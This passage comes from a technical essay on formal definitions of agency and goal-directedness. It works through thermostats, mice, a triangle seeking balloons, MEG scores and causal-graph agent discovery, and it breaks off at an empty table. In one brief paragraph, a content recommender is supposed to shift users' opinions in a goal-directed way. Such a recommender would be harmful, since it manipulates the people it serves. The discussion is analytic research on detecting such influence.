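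Orseau and colleagues use three examples from a later paper of Dennett's to distinguish systems that are best explained by goals from those that are not. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, so we might as well use Newton's laws from the start. A computer that plays a game well is at the other extreme, since its goal is useful for explaining what it does. The thermostat is in between, and Dennett calls it the simplest artefact that can sustain the intentional stance. "If the temperature is below the setting, start heating" and "make sure the temperature is close to the setting" are about equally simple, so neither description has a clear advantage.

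In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett suggests that a goal adds something to an explanation when it unifies behaviours that no single mechanism covers. He imagines an animal that seeks food in many different ways, in response to many different sensory inputs. A physiologist could explain each of these behaviours, but the explanations would have nothing in common that they didn't also share with explanations of behaviours unrelated to food. The thermostat does badly by this standard, because one mechanism covers everything it does. The spinal frog does better, because it has at least four ways of wiping, and their most obvious common feature is that they remove the irritant.

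### Every policy maximises something

It would be simpler to say that an agent is anything that maximises a utility function. Unfortunately, this definition includes everything.

Any deterministic policy π is optimal for some utility function. One such function, u, assigns 1 to a history if every action in it is the one π selects, and 0 otherwise. A system that follows π scores 1 at every step, whatever the environment does. No step can score more than 1, so no policy does better.

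π is also the only optimal policy, except for policies that differ from it only in situations that never arise. A system that departs from π once scores 0 from then on, because its history always contains the departure. With a discount factor of 0.9, following π forever scores 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10, while first departing from it at the third step scores 1 + 0.9 = 1.9.

For the rock, u is 1 as long as the rock has never moved, so a rock that stays put maximises u perfectly. A thermostat with crossed wires, which heats the room only when the room is already warm, perfectly maximises a different function. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) uses a version of the same construction for memoryless policies, with a reward of 1 for taking the policy's action in the current state and 0 for any other action.

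Requiring utility to depend only on outcomes, such as the temperature of the room, and not on actions is not enough to block the proof. A utility function that assigns the same value to every temperature meets this requirement, and every policy maximises it. A useful definition therefore has to require that the goal explain the behaviour better than some alternative does.

### Comparing goal-seekers with devices

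Orseau and colleagues make this comparison using probabilities. They call a system a *device* when they describe it directly by its input-output mapping, and an *agent* when they describe it by the function it optimises. Every system can be described both ways, so they ask which kind of description makes the observed behaviour more probable.

1. Take a large set of possible input-output rules and give each rule d a prior weight w_d. The probability of the outputs y given the inputs x, if the system is a device, is the weighted average M_d = Σ w_d × d(y | x). This average is called a mixture.
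2. Take a set of possible utility functions and give each one a weight w_u. For each u, work out the best actions in the environment, and suppose that the system takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and makes a mistake with probability ε. Since ε is unknown, average over its possible values to get a prediction π_u. The mixture for agents is M_g = Σ w_u × π_u(y | x).
3. Give the two mixtures equal prior probabilities of one half.
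4. Apply Bayes' rule, which gives P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

The more goals a mixture includes, the less weight each one gets on average. If a set contains a billion equally likely goals, the one that fits the behaviour has a weight of only one in a billion. This is how the test deals with the rock's made-up utility function. The set may include the function "do exactly what this system does", but it also includes similar functions for every other system, and the weight is divided among them.

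An example shows why the thermostat is a borderline case. It uses invented numbers with the formulas from Orseau and colleagues. Suppose we take 20 readings, ten at 18 degrees and ten at 22, and the thermostat switches the heating on at every 18 and off at every 22.

The device mixture starts with no information about what the thermostat does at either temperature. At 18 degrees, it assigns probability 1/2 to the first response, 2/3 to a second response of the same kind, then 3/4, and so on up to 10/11 for the tenth. The product of these ten fractions is 1/11. The readings at 22 degrees contribute another factor of 1/11, so M_d = 1/121.

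Now suppose that an agent might want the room to be close to 10, 20 or 30 degrees, with each goal equally likely. Only the 20-degree goal fits the thermostat's behavior. Under that goal, the thermostat has taken the best action 20 times in a row, which has probability 1/21 by the same arithmetic. Multiplying by the goal's weight of 1/3 gives M_g = 1/63, plus a negligible amount from the other goals. The odds that the thermostat is an agent are therefore 121 to 63, or about 1.9 to 1.

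If we instead admit twelve possible targets, from 0 to 55 degrees in steps of five, the weight of the right one falls to 1/12 and M_g falls to 1/252. The odds are then about 2.1 to 1 that the thermostat is a device. (More readings would gradually favour the agent, because the device mixture has to learn how the thermostat responds to each temperature separately, while the agent mixture only has to learn how reliably it pursues its goal.)

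### The triangle and the balloons

Orseau and colleagues tried the test on a triangle moving around a grid that contains walls and four coloured balloons. The test's result depends only on the triangle's route. The triangle didn't choose this route, since the experimenter could make it follow any sequence of moves.

A device model of the triangle could make each move depend on the previous move and the contents of the square ahead. These two inputs have 24 possible combinations, which allow about 10^14 deterministic rules. An agent model could give the triangle any one of the four balloons as its goal.

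Each result is a negative log likelihood, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the mixture gave to the route. Lower figures are better, and a difference of 1 multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.7. When the triangle went straight to a balloon, for example, the difference was 18.16 − 11.31 = 6.85, so the odds that it was an agent were e^6.85 to 1, or about 940 to 1.

| What the triangle did | Device | Agent | Approximate odds |
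| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | 290 million to 1 for device |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 940 to 1 for agent |
| Took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | 83.53 | 72.04 | 98,000 to 1 for agent |
| Followed the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | 110 billion to 1 for device |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | 12 to 1 for device |

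(For the wall-following route, the paper also prints a figure for the agent's final probability that doesn't match these likelihoods. It implies odds of about 30 million to 1, which still favour the device.)

The inefficient route to a balloon gave higher odds that the triangle was an agent than the perfectly efficient route did, because evidence accumulates over a longer route. Even a wasteful 66-step route contains many moves that make sense only if the triangle's goal is to reach that balloon.

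The odds for the random route are less informative than they look, because neither a rule nor a goal explains random movement. Giving all four directions a probability of 1/4 on each of the 100 moves would have scored 100 × ln 4 = 138.63, which is better than either mixture. The test has no option for "neither", so the result only shows which mixture fit slightly less badly.

In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon, changed course before reaching it, and went to a different one. The device mixture scored 64.49, and an agent mixture in which the goal never changes scored 92.14, so the odds were about a trillion to one that the triangle was a device. Orseau and colleagues then allowed agents to switch goals, with probability 1/(t + 1) at step t. This new agent mixture scored 30.30 on the same route, which changed the odds to about 700 trillion to one in favor of an agent.

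The verdict therefore depends on which hypotheses the observer admits. Orseau and colleagues accept this and call the probability subjective. This matters for the results on circling and wall-following, because all four of the admitted goals were balloons. Orseau and colleagues prefer to describe the wall-follower by the simple rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right", though they concede that it is tempting to say it "wants to avoid walls". The rule may well be the better description, but the experiment didn't compare it with wanting to avoid walls, and showed only that it explains the behavior better than wanting a balloon does.

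### When a reactive system looks like an agent

The test does not depend on how a system produces its outputs, so a purely reactive system can count as an agent. Orseau and colleagues give the example of one of the neural networks in AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. The full program searches through possible continuations of the game, but this network plays at a high level without any search. To describe the network mechanically, we would have to list a huge number of apparently arbitrary weights. The description "it wants to win at Go" is much shorter and predicts the network's moves fairly well.

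The test therefore directly conflicts with definitions that require an agent to compare the consequences of its actions. It also explains why some memoryless policies count as agents and others don't. Citing a goal makes the description of the network much shorter because the network's rule is so long, but it doesn't shorten the description of the thermostat, whose rule is already very short.

However, how much shorter the goal description is depends on which devices we allow. Suppose we count every computer program as a device and give shorter programs more weight. One of those programs contains the rules of Go and instructions to search for a winning move. It counts as a device because it maps inputs to outputs, yet it is hardly longer than the goal description. Orseau and colleagues point out that a program can include an interpreter that turns any goal into behaviour, so an agent's device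 description is never longer than its goal description by more than the length of the interpreter.

This limits the odds the test can give in favor of an agent. If the interpreter takes c bits, M_d is always at least 2^(−c) × M_g, so the odds can never exceed 2^c to 1, no matter how long we watch. Even an unrealistically short interpreter of 10 bits would limit them to 1,024 to 1.

Orseau and colleagues suggest giving less weight to programs that take a long time to run. Searching through a game of Go takes a very long time, so a device that contains a planner loses most of its weight. The agent mixture isn't penalized for the time its planning takes, and they warn that everything may then look like an agent. To compensate, they propose squaring the weight of each goal, so that a goal with a 10-bit description gets 2^(−20) instead of 2^(−10). They give no argument that this is exactly the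 right penalty, and a different one would change which systems are classified as agents.

The dependence on computing time fits Dennett's idea quite well. The intentional stance is useful to people because they can't calculate what a brain or a neural network will do from its parts. An observer with unlimited computing power would gain little or nothing from attributing goals to them.

### As-if agents

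In *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2025), McGregor, timorl and Virgo ask which beliefs and goals we could consistently attribute to a thermostat, whether or not it is a true agent. They call agency attributed in this way "as-if" agency. A companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), contains the technical details.

In one formal account, a theorist knows a system's whole policy, including how it would respond to inputs it has never received. The theorist describes an imaginary environment with a success signal, which the system may be unable to observe. If the system's policy maximises the probability of at least one success in that environment, the theorist may treat the system as if it believed it was in that environment and wanted that success. The imaginary environment can be completely different from the real one.

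Every system turns out to have at least one such interpretation, though it may be trivial. McGregor and colleagues also ask which policies are *uniquely* optimal for some imaginary environment, and the answer is exactly the deterministic ones. For a deterministic policy, they use an environment in which the system loses all hope of success as soon as it does anything else, which closely resembles the utility function in the proof above. A random policy can't be uniquely optimal, because it is a mixture of deterministic policies that would each do just as well. (This changes if we compare only policies with limited memory. In the two-state problem with one observation, tossing a fair coin was better than every other memoryless policy.)

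The interpretations are also far from unique. In loose terms, here are three for a thermostat that turns the heating on below 20 degrees and off otherwise:

| What it believes | What it wants |
| --- | --- |
| heating warms the room | a temperature close to 20 degrees |
| heating cools the room, and the room warms up without it | a temperature as far from 20 degrees as possible |
| any departure from its rule means permanent failure | not to fail |

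All three fit everything the thermostat does or would do, so no experiment on its behaviour could decide between them. We prefer the first because we assume that the thermostat's beliefs are roughly true, which McGregor and colleagues deliberately don't assume. They count the variety as a strength of their account, because an observer who takes the intentional stance also has some choice about how to apply it.

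Another odd consequence of their success condition is that the beliefs we attribute to a system can reflect what it wants as well as the evidence it has received. Suppose that a system's first action succeeds with probability 0.9, which puts it in situation X, and otherwise fails, which puts it in situation Y. The system can't tell which situation it is in. In X, action A would bring a second success, and in Y, action B would bring a first. Only the first success matters, so the system should choose B, which makes at least one success certain, while A would leave the probability at 0.9. An observer who inferred the system's beliefs from its behaviour might conclude that it was sure it was in Y, although the probability of Y is only 0.1.

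McGregor and colleagues describe their result about deterministic policies as a challenge for the test of agents against devices. If every deterministic policy is the unique best way to achieve some goal, then agents have no distinctive behaviour for a test to detect. The test can still give an answer, but only from the weights that the observer puts on different goals and devices. They acknowledge that their own framework has no such weights. It shows which interpretations are consistent, but not which are natural or useful, so it leaves out Dennett's point that the intentional stance is much more productive for some systems than for others.

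### Measuring goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) replaces the choice between agent and device with a score. A system is goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that we predict its behaviour better by assuming it pursues that function than by assuming it acts completely at random.

To calculate the score, we need to know what behaviour a goal predicts. It would be too strict to predict perfect behaviour, since a clumsy mouse can want cheese. For each level of success, MacDermott and colleagues therefore take the policy with maximum entropy, which is the most random policy that achieves that level. For a single decision, this policy chooses each option with a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility). If β is zero, the choice is random, and as β increases, the better options become more likely. The score, maximum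 entropy goal-directedness or MEG, uses whichever of these policies predicts best:

MEG(π) = max over π′ of E_π[ Σ ( ln π′(D | information) − ln(1/n_D) ) ].

Here π is the system's actual policy, π′ is one of the maximum-entropy policies, and the sum runs over the decisions D, each of which has n_D options.

In their example, a mouse sees whether a piece of cheese is to its left or its right, and then moves. Suppose it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best π′ also does this, with an average log probability of 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. A random guess gives ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one decision with two options.

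Doubling every utility doesn't change the score, because halving β then gives the same policy. The score is zero if the system's decisions can't affect the goal, so a thermostat with no boiler attached isn't goal-directed towards a warm room. If we don't know a system's goal, we can choose a target variable, such as who ends up with the cheese, and take the highest score across utility functions that depend on that variable.

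The triviality proof shows that every deterministic policy gets the maximum score if the target includes the system's own actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore recommend targets that exclude actions, and note that it would not be very insightful to measure how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it outputs. But the score may be misleadingly low if the target omits the variable the system is actually directed towards.

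The first two scores in this table come from their paper, and the rest apply their formula to other simple cases.

| System | Target | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time | getting the cheese | 0.19 |
| Mouse that always goes towards the cheese | getting the cheese | 0.69 |
| Mouse that always goes away from the cheese | getting the cheese | 0.69 |
| Mouse that always goes right, wherever the cheese is | getting the cheese | 0 |
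| Thermostat, if the room is cold half the time and heating a warm room makes it too hot | a comfortable room | 0.69 |
| Withdrawal reflex, if half of the stimuli are painful | stopping the pain | 0.35 |

The mouse that avoids the cheese scores as highly as the one that seeks it, because both are equally unlikely to behave that way by accident. The reflex scores less than the thermostat because the goal doesn't predict that the leg will stay still when the stimulus isn't painful. In that case, bending the leg makes no difference to pain. The reflex would score 0.69 if the target also included the effort of bending.

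MacDermott and colleagues also tested the measure on a 4-by-10 grid, where the system has to reach a goal square while avoiding a cliff, and wind sometimes pushes it off course. The optimal policy scored 37.8 with a single goal square, and 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9 when they extended the goal to two, three and four squares. They explain the general fall by saying that more policies succeed at an easier task, so success is weaker evidence that the system was trying.

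MacDermott and colleagues then searched for the utility function that best predicted the same optimal policies, and the scores stayed between 32.1 and 35.4. With more goal squares, the policy still led to the nearest ones, so it looked like the policy of a system with only those squares as goals. With a single goal square, the best function they found scored 34.3, below the 37.8 for the true goal, even though the best-fitting function should score at least as high as the true one. They warn that their search may miss the best function, so it gives only a lower bound.

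### A single choice and a rock in a pipe

Kenton and colleagues raise two objections to the test of agents against devices, which they describe as testing whether a goal lets us compress the system's behaviour. The first is that some policies are too short to compress. If a system makes a single choice between left and right, its policy is only one bit long, and no goal has a shorter description. Yet a person who makes one such choice for a good reason is surely an agent.

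A goal can at most predict the choice with certainty, while a random guess gives it a probability of one half. The evidence for a goal therefore can't exceed 2 to 1, and the maximum MEG score of 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. Watching the same choice many times doesn't help much, because if the mouse on the icy floor always tries to go right, "it wants the cheese" and "it always goes right" predict exactly the same thing.

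This objection is serious if these methods are meant to define agency, but less serious if they only measure evidence for it. MacDermott and colleagues interpret their score as a measure of evidence, and stress that a lack of evidence for goal-directedness doesn't show that it is absent. On that reading, the person may well be an agent, but one choice between left and right isn't enough to tell.

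The other objection concerns a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock does exactly what is needed to reduce the flow of water. Kenton and colleagues argue that a test based only on what a system actually does may therefore wrongly classify the rock as an agent.

This is not obviously a problem for Orseau and colleagues' test. "Stay put" is about as short as a rule can be, while "reduce the flow" also requires working out what staying put does to the water. A reasonable set of devices would include that rule with substantial weight. The test is more vulnerable to complicated accidents. If someone wired a machine at random and it happened to play excellent Go, the test would favour classifying it as an agent, although nothing had selected its moves for their effects. Such an accident is extremely unlikely, so the test would rarely go wrong this way.

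The objection works better against MEG. Suppose we model the rock as having two options, staying and moving, with the flow of water as the target. Staying is the only best option and the rock always stays, so it scores 0.69, the same as the mouse that always finds the cheese. If we model the rock as having no alternative, it scores zero, because there is nothing to predict. If it has both options but the pipe is too wide half the time, so that water gets past whatever the rock does, the goal predicts its behaviour only when the pipe is narrow, and the score falls to 0.35. The score therefore depends on which options and which pipes the modeller includes, even though the rock does the same thing throughout.

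MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG is limited because it measures how well a goal predicts behaviour only in the circumstances the system normally meets. They suggest that changing those circumstances might help tell true goals from spurious ones. Kenton and colleagues base their own definition on this kind of change, asking whether the system would adapt if its actions had different effects.

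### Why simplicity does not reveal a system's goals

Orseau and colleagues assume that an agent usually takes the best action and occasionally makes a random mistake, and MacDermott and colleagues make a similar assumption. But people often make systematic mistakes. They may be overconfident, or plan badly in the same way every time. To infer what such a person wants, we also have to infer what kinds of mistakes they make.

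Armstrong and Mindermann study this problem by splitting a policy into two parts. A *reward function* R represents what the person wants, and a *planner* p turns any reward function into a policy. The pair is compatible with the person's actual policy π if p(R) = π. They assume that the observer knows the environment and the whole of π, so the observer would learn nothing more by watching the person for longer.

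Any reward function is compatible with any policy, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward function and produces that policy. Someone who loses every game of chess might want to win but play badly, want to lose and be good at it, or have no preference. We can't determine which from her moves alone, even if we know what she would do in every possible position.

It is natural to reply that we should choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't help, even if we measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the pair. Three strange pairs are always compatible with π:

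| Planner | Reward function |
| --- | --- |
| produces π whatever the reward is | 0 for everything |
| takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing what π does, 0 otherwise |
| takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for doing what π does, 0 otherwise |

Applying the planner to the reward function in any compatible pair gives us π, so the shortest description of a pair can't be much shorter than the shortest description of π. We can construct each of the strange pairs from π with a few extra instructions, so they are all close to this minimum length, and no sensible pair can be much simpler.

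Simplicity also can't distinguish a goal from its opposite. If a planner p and a reward function R are compatible with a policy π, we can reverse every reward and use a planner that reverses them back before applying p. The policy is the same and the description is only slightly longer. Describing a loser as someone who wants to win but plays badly is therefore about as simple as describing them as someone who wants to lose and plays to lose.

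They also argue that the sensible pair is probably much more complex than the strange ones. It would have to specify exactly how strong each of a person's biases is, and people's judgements about what is rational vary between cultures, between individuals, and within one person over time. This part of the argument is less secure, and they present it as a conjecture. They point out that description length depends on the programming language, and that we could invent a language in which the sensible pair is the shortest. Their result applies to languages in which a few basic operations, such as reversing a reward function, have short programs.

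The first strange pair is effectively a device, since it produces its behaviour without reference to any goal. The second uses the same construction as the triviality proof, a reward function chosen so that only π is optimal. So if we judge descriptions only by length and put no limit on computing time, a device is never much more complicated than the best goal-based description. The odds in the test of agents against devices have a ceiling for the same reason.

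People nevertheless often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they didn't learn from observation alone. They call these "normative assumptions" because they concern which goals, and which ways of pursuing them, are reasonable. Dennett builds similar assumptions into the intentional stance by telling us to attribute the beliefs and desires that a system *ought* to have.

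## Agents as systems that would adapt their policy

On the icy floor, a mouse that wants the cheese and a mouse that always goes right do the same thing, because the cheese is usually on the right. We could tell them apart by moving the cheese. Kenton and colleagues base their definition of agency on this kind of experiment. They define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. They published the definition in 2022, with a journal version in 2023.

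Because the definition concerns what a system would do, it can classify two systems differently even if they have behaved identically so far. It also works for a system that makes a single choice between two options, which gave the goal-based tests almost no evidence. Nobody has to specify beforehand who the decision-makers are or what they want, since the experiments are supposed to reveal both.

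### Putting the rules into the graph

A *causal graph* has an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. For the mouse, the variables are the direction it chooses (D), the square it ends up on (X) and whether it gets the cheese (U), and the arrows run D → X → U. Each variable also has an equation that gives its value from its direct causes and some random noise.

An *intervention* replaces one of these equations. If someone picks up the mouse and puts it on the left square, the equation for X becomes "X = left". This changes the mouse's chance of getting the cheese but not the direction it chose, because an intervention only affects variables further along the arrows. A *soft* intervention may leave the variable partly dependent on its causes. For example, if someone salts the ice, where the mouse ends up still depends on the direction it chose.

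This graph has no variable for the mouse's decision rule, so it can't show whether that rule depends on the ice and the cheese. Kenton and colleagues therefore add a *mechanism variable* for each of D, X and U, which they call *object-level* variables. A mechanism variable sets how its object-level variable depends on its causes. For D, it is the mouse's decision rule. For X, it is the probability p that the mouse moves the way it intends, and for U, it is the probability q that the cheese is on the right.

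Kenton and colleagues adapted this approach from *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023), which adds mechanism variables to games in which the modeller has already labelled the decisions and utilities. They start without these labels and try to work them out by experiment.

Causal modellers often assume that mechanisms are independent of each other. For example, the physical law relating altitude to air temperature is the same in a mountainous country as in a flat one. An agent's decision rule is an exception. The mouse gets the cheese with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) if it goes right, and otherwise with one minus that probability:

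| Moves as intended (p) | Cheese on the right (q) | Going right wins | Going left wins | Best rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.45 | right |

If the cheese moves, so that q falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the two figures swap, and a mouse that knows about the change will start going left. The same happens if the floor gets so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the wrong side. In the last row, the cheese moves only some of the time, so q falls to 0.6. This changes the odds but not the best rule, so an experimenter who tried only this change would wrongly conclude that the mouse doesn't adapt.

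The mouse also has to find out about the change. Kenton and colleagues suppose that it plays many times and can adjust its rule between episodes. An intervention on a mechanism lasts through every episode, so the mouse can learn about it. An intervention on an object-level variable happens in a single episode, after the mouse has settled on its rule. If q is set to 0.1 for one episode without warning, the mouse still goes right and gets the cheese with probability 0.3.

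### Distinguishing goals from means

The mouse adapts its rule both to the ice and to the cheese, but presumably it cares only about the cheese. Kenton and colleagues capture this difference with *terminal edges*. An arrow from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V is terminal if:

- V's mechanism still responds to W's mechanism after we remove W's effects on other variables, and
- V's mechanism stops responding to it after we remove V's effects on other variables.

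The arrow from the cheese's placement to the mouse's rule meets both conditions. Getting the cheese has no further effects in the model, so there is nothing to remove. If an experimenter carried the mouse to a random square regardless of what it did, the mouse would have no reason to respond to the cheese's location.

The arrow from the ice to the rule fails the first condition because the ice matters to the mouse only through its effect on the chances of getting cheese. Suppose the mouse gets cheese in half of the episodes, wherever it ends up. Its position no longer matters, so it has no reason to respond to how slippery the floor is.

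*Discovering when an agent is present in a system* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), a summary for a general audience, mentions only the first condition. But the second is needed to exclude systems that respond to a change, but not for the sake of their effects. For example, suppose the cheese is in a refrigerator that makes the nearby floor icier. The ice then responds to where the cheese is, but it would respond in the same way if the mouse's position had no effect on whether the mouse ate, so the second condition rules out the ice as a decision-maker.

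### The discovery procedure

The whole procedure has four steps:

1. Choose two variables, hold all the others fixed by intervention, vary one of the two, and draw an arrow if the other responds. Do this for every ordered pair, including the mechanisms. The mouse example has six variables, and so 30 ordered pairs.
2. For each arrow between mechanisms, repeat the experiment with the relevant effects removed, to see whether the arrow is terminal.
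3. If a terminal edge enters a variable's mechanism, label the variable a decision. If a terminal edge leaves its mechanism, label it a utility. Everything else is a chance variable.
4. Assign decisions and utilities that terminal edges connect, directly or through each other, to the same agent.

For the mouse, this makes D a decision, U its utility and X a chance variable. If no mechanism in a system responds to any other, the procedure finds no agents and returns an ordinary causal graph.

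Kenton and colleagues also use adaptation to distinguish influencing something from trying to influence it. One of their examples is a content recommender that can shift users' opinions. An earlier proposal was to reward the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user, rather than for actual clicks, so that it would have no incentive to change opinions. But if engineers built that model from past users' clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations would change the predictions, and therefore the system's policy. Kenton and colleagues conclude that such a system might be influencing people in a goal-directed way. The graph in the earlier proposal was the same however engineers built the user model, so it could not reveal the problem.

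### What the theorem assumes

Kenton and colleagues prove that if a system really is a causal game, the procedure recovers its correct graph under five assumptions:

- Agents choose the best rule available to them after any intervention on the mechanisms. If there are several agents, each one's rule is best given the others' rules.
- An agent that has several equally good rules always chooses among them in the same order of preference, so it never switches rules for no reason.
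- Only decisions have terminal edges entering their mechanisms.
- The experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any deterministic way.
- Each agent has at least one decision and one utility, and the causal paths from decisions to utilities link everything that belongs to one agent and nothing that belongs to different agents.

Philosophically, the most important assumption is that only decisions have incoming terminal edges. The theorem therefore assumes, rather than proves, that anything that adapts for the sake of its effects is a decision. Given that assumption, it shows that the experiments would find every decision. Someone who thinks that decisions also require deliberation could accept the proof and still reject the definition.

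The last assumption fails in some ordinary cases. If a person and a robot assistant share the same utility, the procedure treats them as one agent. If one player's choice affects only another player's payoff, the procedure may treat that choice as a chance event, even though the player could use her rule to influence the other player's behavior.

The procedure will still find a decision when three weaker conditions hold: the model includes the agent's goal or a step towards it, that goal or step matters enough to shape the agent's behaviour, and the experimenter can make changes that alter the best rule and that the agent can respond to. However, it may then also label some things as decisions when they aren't.

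### Systems and their makers

In the example of the thermostat whose heater starts to cool the room, an arrow runs from the heater's mechanism to the thermostat's rule only if the system includes the designers. Kenton and colleagues therefore say that the thermostat alone is not an agent, but the thermostat together with its creation process is.

They say the same about policies trained with reinforcement learning. Suppose engineers train a robot mouse on the icy floor until it always goes right, and freeze its policy. When they move the cheese to the left, the robot keeps going right and its success rate falls from 0.7 to 0.3. If they retrained it, it would learn to go left. So the policy and the training process together are an agent, but the frozen policy alone is not.

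This also gives the right result for the rock. A rock that fell into the pipe by chance doesn't adapt even if we include the process that put it there, whereas a plumber would have chosen a bigger rock for a wider pipe.

"The thermostat with its creation process" is a strange object, because it combines a device with engineers who may have retired years ago. The engineers would adapt their designs whether or not we counted the thermostat as part of them, so it seems simpler to say that the engineers are agents and the thermostat is something they made. Kenton and colleagues respond that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. That is a good reason to study how a thermostat came about, but a weaker one for calling the combination an agent. The combined description is most useful when the maker isn't a person, as with a training algorithm or natural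 selection.

### The exchange about reflexes

Kenton and colleagues also described their work in a post on the AI Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss AI safety. Ryan Carey, who co-wrote the work on causal games that their paper builds on, commented on the post.

Carey thinks the definition works well once a modeller has divided the variables into object-level and mechanism variables. But to apply it to a physical system, we need to know what counts as a policy, and whether any of the policy's causes count as representations of the system's influence on the world. Carey says these causes can only be representations, because an action's effects on the world cannot affect the policy that produced the action.

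He asks whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. He also asks whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a representation of a desire to save its queen, and how accurate the ant's belief about the coming battle would have to be for the representation to count. He doubts that the paper answers these questions formally, or that anyone could, because they "don't seem to have objectively right or wrong answers". He thinks the definition brings some conceptual clarity but mainly shows how hard it is to identify agents.

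Tom Everitt, one of the paper's authors, agreed that the method relies on a division of the variables. He said the paper should perhaps have given more prominence to an appendix that derives the division from repeated play. He replied that evolution would have given people a different reflex in a different world, so the reflex "reflects an agentic decision by evolution". On this view, a reflex is like a thermostat, which inherits its agency from its designers. He gave the same answer about the ant.

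In response to the question about accuracy, Everitt suggested a category of "proper agents", which are agentic in themselves and don't just inherit agency from evolution, design or training. He thought an ant probably wouldn't quite qualify, but a human would, because people can adapt to a new environment without evolving again. He described these thoughts as half-developed.

Everitt and Carey disagree less about the purpose of the definition. Everitt wrote in another comment that the work's main value is to clarify concepts, and that it hardly matters whether practical algorithms for causal discovery exist. Carey had already granted that the paper brings clarity. They still disagree about whether a definition can be clear if it depends on a division of variables that it does not supply.

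### Whether evolution decides

The phrase "a different world" in Everitt's reply is too broad. Under the definition, the reflex is a decision only if it would change because the effects of withdrawing the foot had changed. The reflex would also be different if other mutations had occurred, but that would not make it a decision.

If most sharp objects on the ground had barbs, pulling the foot away would do more damage than leaving it in place. People with a weaker reflex would tend to leave more descendants, and the reflex would probably weaken over many generations. If instead withdrawal had no effect on how many descendants people left, selection would not favour one version of the reflex over another. So the reflex plausibly meets the conditions for a decision, as long as we count the whole lineage as the system.

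The "probably" matters because the lineage might instead keep the reflex and develop thicker soles, or it might die out. Natural selection can only favour variants that happen to arise, so it doesn't reliably find the best rule, whereas the theorem assumes that agents do. We can be more confident about the thermostat's designers, who would only need to be told that the heater had changed.

The terminal edges also lead to a surprising conclusion about what the goal is. If damage to the foot had no effect on the number of descendants, the reflex would no longer evolve in response to whether withdrawing prevents damage. Keeping the foot intact is therefore only a means, and the utility variable is the number of descendants. Someone who steps on a pin wants the pain to stop, which is a different goal. (If the model leaves descendants out, the label moves to a variable that is still included.)

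Evolution makes decisions under the procedure's definition, where a "decision" is just something that adapts for the sake of its effects. Natural selection doesn't compare options or predict what they would lead to, so it wouldn't qualify under a definition that requires either. Saying that evolution makes "an agentic decision" adds nothing to saying that the reflex exists because of what it did for earlier generations, and it makes the process sound more like planning than it is.

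Everitt's reply also doesn't quite answer Carey's question of whether the reflex is a policy, because it is about where the reflex came from. In the reinforcement learning sense, a spinal cord implements a policy whatever its history. But Carey was asking how to find the variable in a physical system that should play the role of the policy, and we can't determine that from evolutionary history.

### Deriving the mechanisms from repeated play

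The appendix that Everitt recommends is more relevant to that question. It uses a *bandit*, a problem in which a learner repeatedly chooses a lever and receives a payout. Kenton and colleagues start with two rounds and derive the graph as follows:

1. Draw an arrow from the lever to the payout in each round, and give each variable its mechanism. The lever's mechanism is the learner's rule, and the payout's mechanism is how generously each lever pays. Then draw arrows from the lever and the payout in round one to the rule in round two, because the learner uses what happened.
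2. Remove the lever and the payout of round one from the graph, but keep any influence that passed through them. The generosity of the levers in round one affected the payout, which affected the rule in round two, so there is now a direct arrow from generosity to the rule.
3. Merge the two generosity variables into one, and likewise the two rules. Observing the merged rule means observing it in round two. Intervening on a merged variable means changing it in both rounds.

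The graph therefore has an arrow from the generosity of the levers to the learner's rule. Kenton and colleagues label the arrow terminal, because the payout has no further effects in the graph. The choice of lever is then a decision, and the payout is its utility.

Suppose a learner pulls the left lever first, then pulls it again if it pays and switches if it doesn't. If the left lever pays with probability 0.8, the learner pulls it again in round two with probability 0.8. If someone lowers the payout probability to 0.2 in both rounds, the chance of a second pull also falls to 0.2. Lowering it only in round two is too late to affect the second pull. A change to the payout probability therefore counts as a change to the mechanism only if it lasts across rounds.

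This partly answers Carey's point about representations. Although an action can't affect the rule that produced it, its effects can shape the rule for later actions without the learner representing anything. Similarly, an ant might fight because earlier ants protected their queens by fighting. A representation seems necessary only when a system adapts to a change before experiencing its effects, such as when a person hears that the cheese has moved and immediately goes left.

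Strictly applied, the official test finds no decision in the simple learner. Suppose the payout no longer depends on the lever. If both levers always pay, the learner stays with the left one, and if neither ever pays, it switches to the right one. Its rule still responds to the payouts even though its choice makes no difference to them, which violates the second condition for a terminal edge. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that agents never switch between equally good rules, but real learners often might.

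A bigger problem is that somebody has to decide what counts as a round. The answers for all the usual cases depend on this choice:

| System | What counts as a round | Does its rule respond to the effects in earlier rounds? |
| --- | --- | --- |
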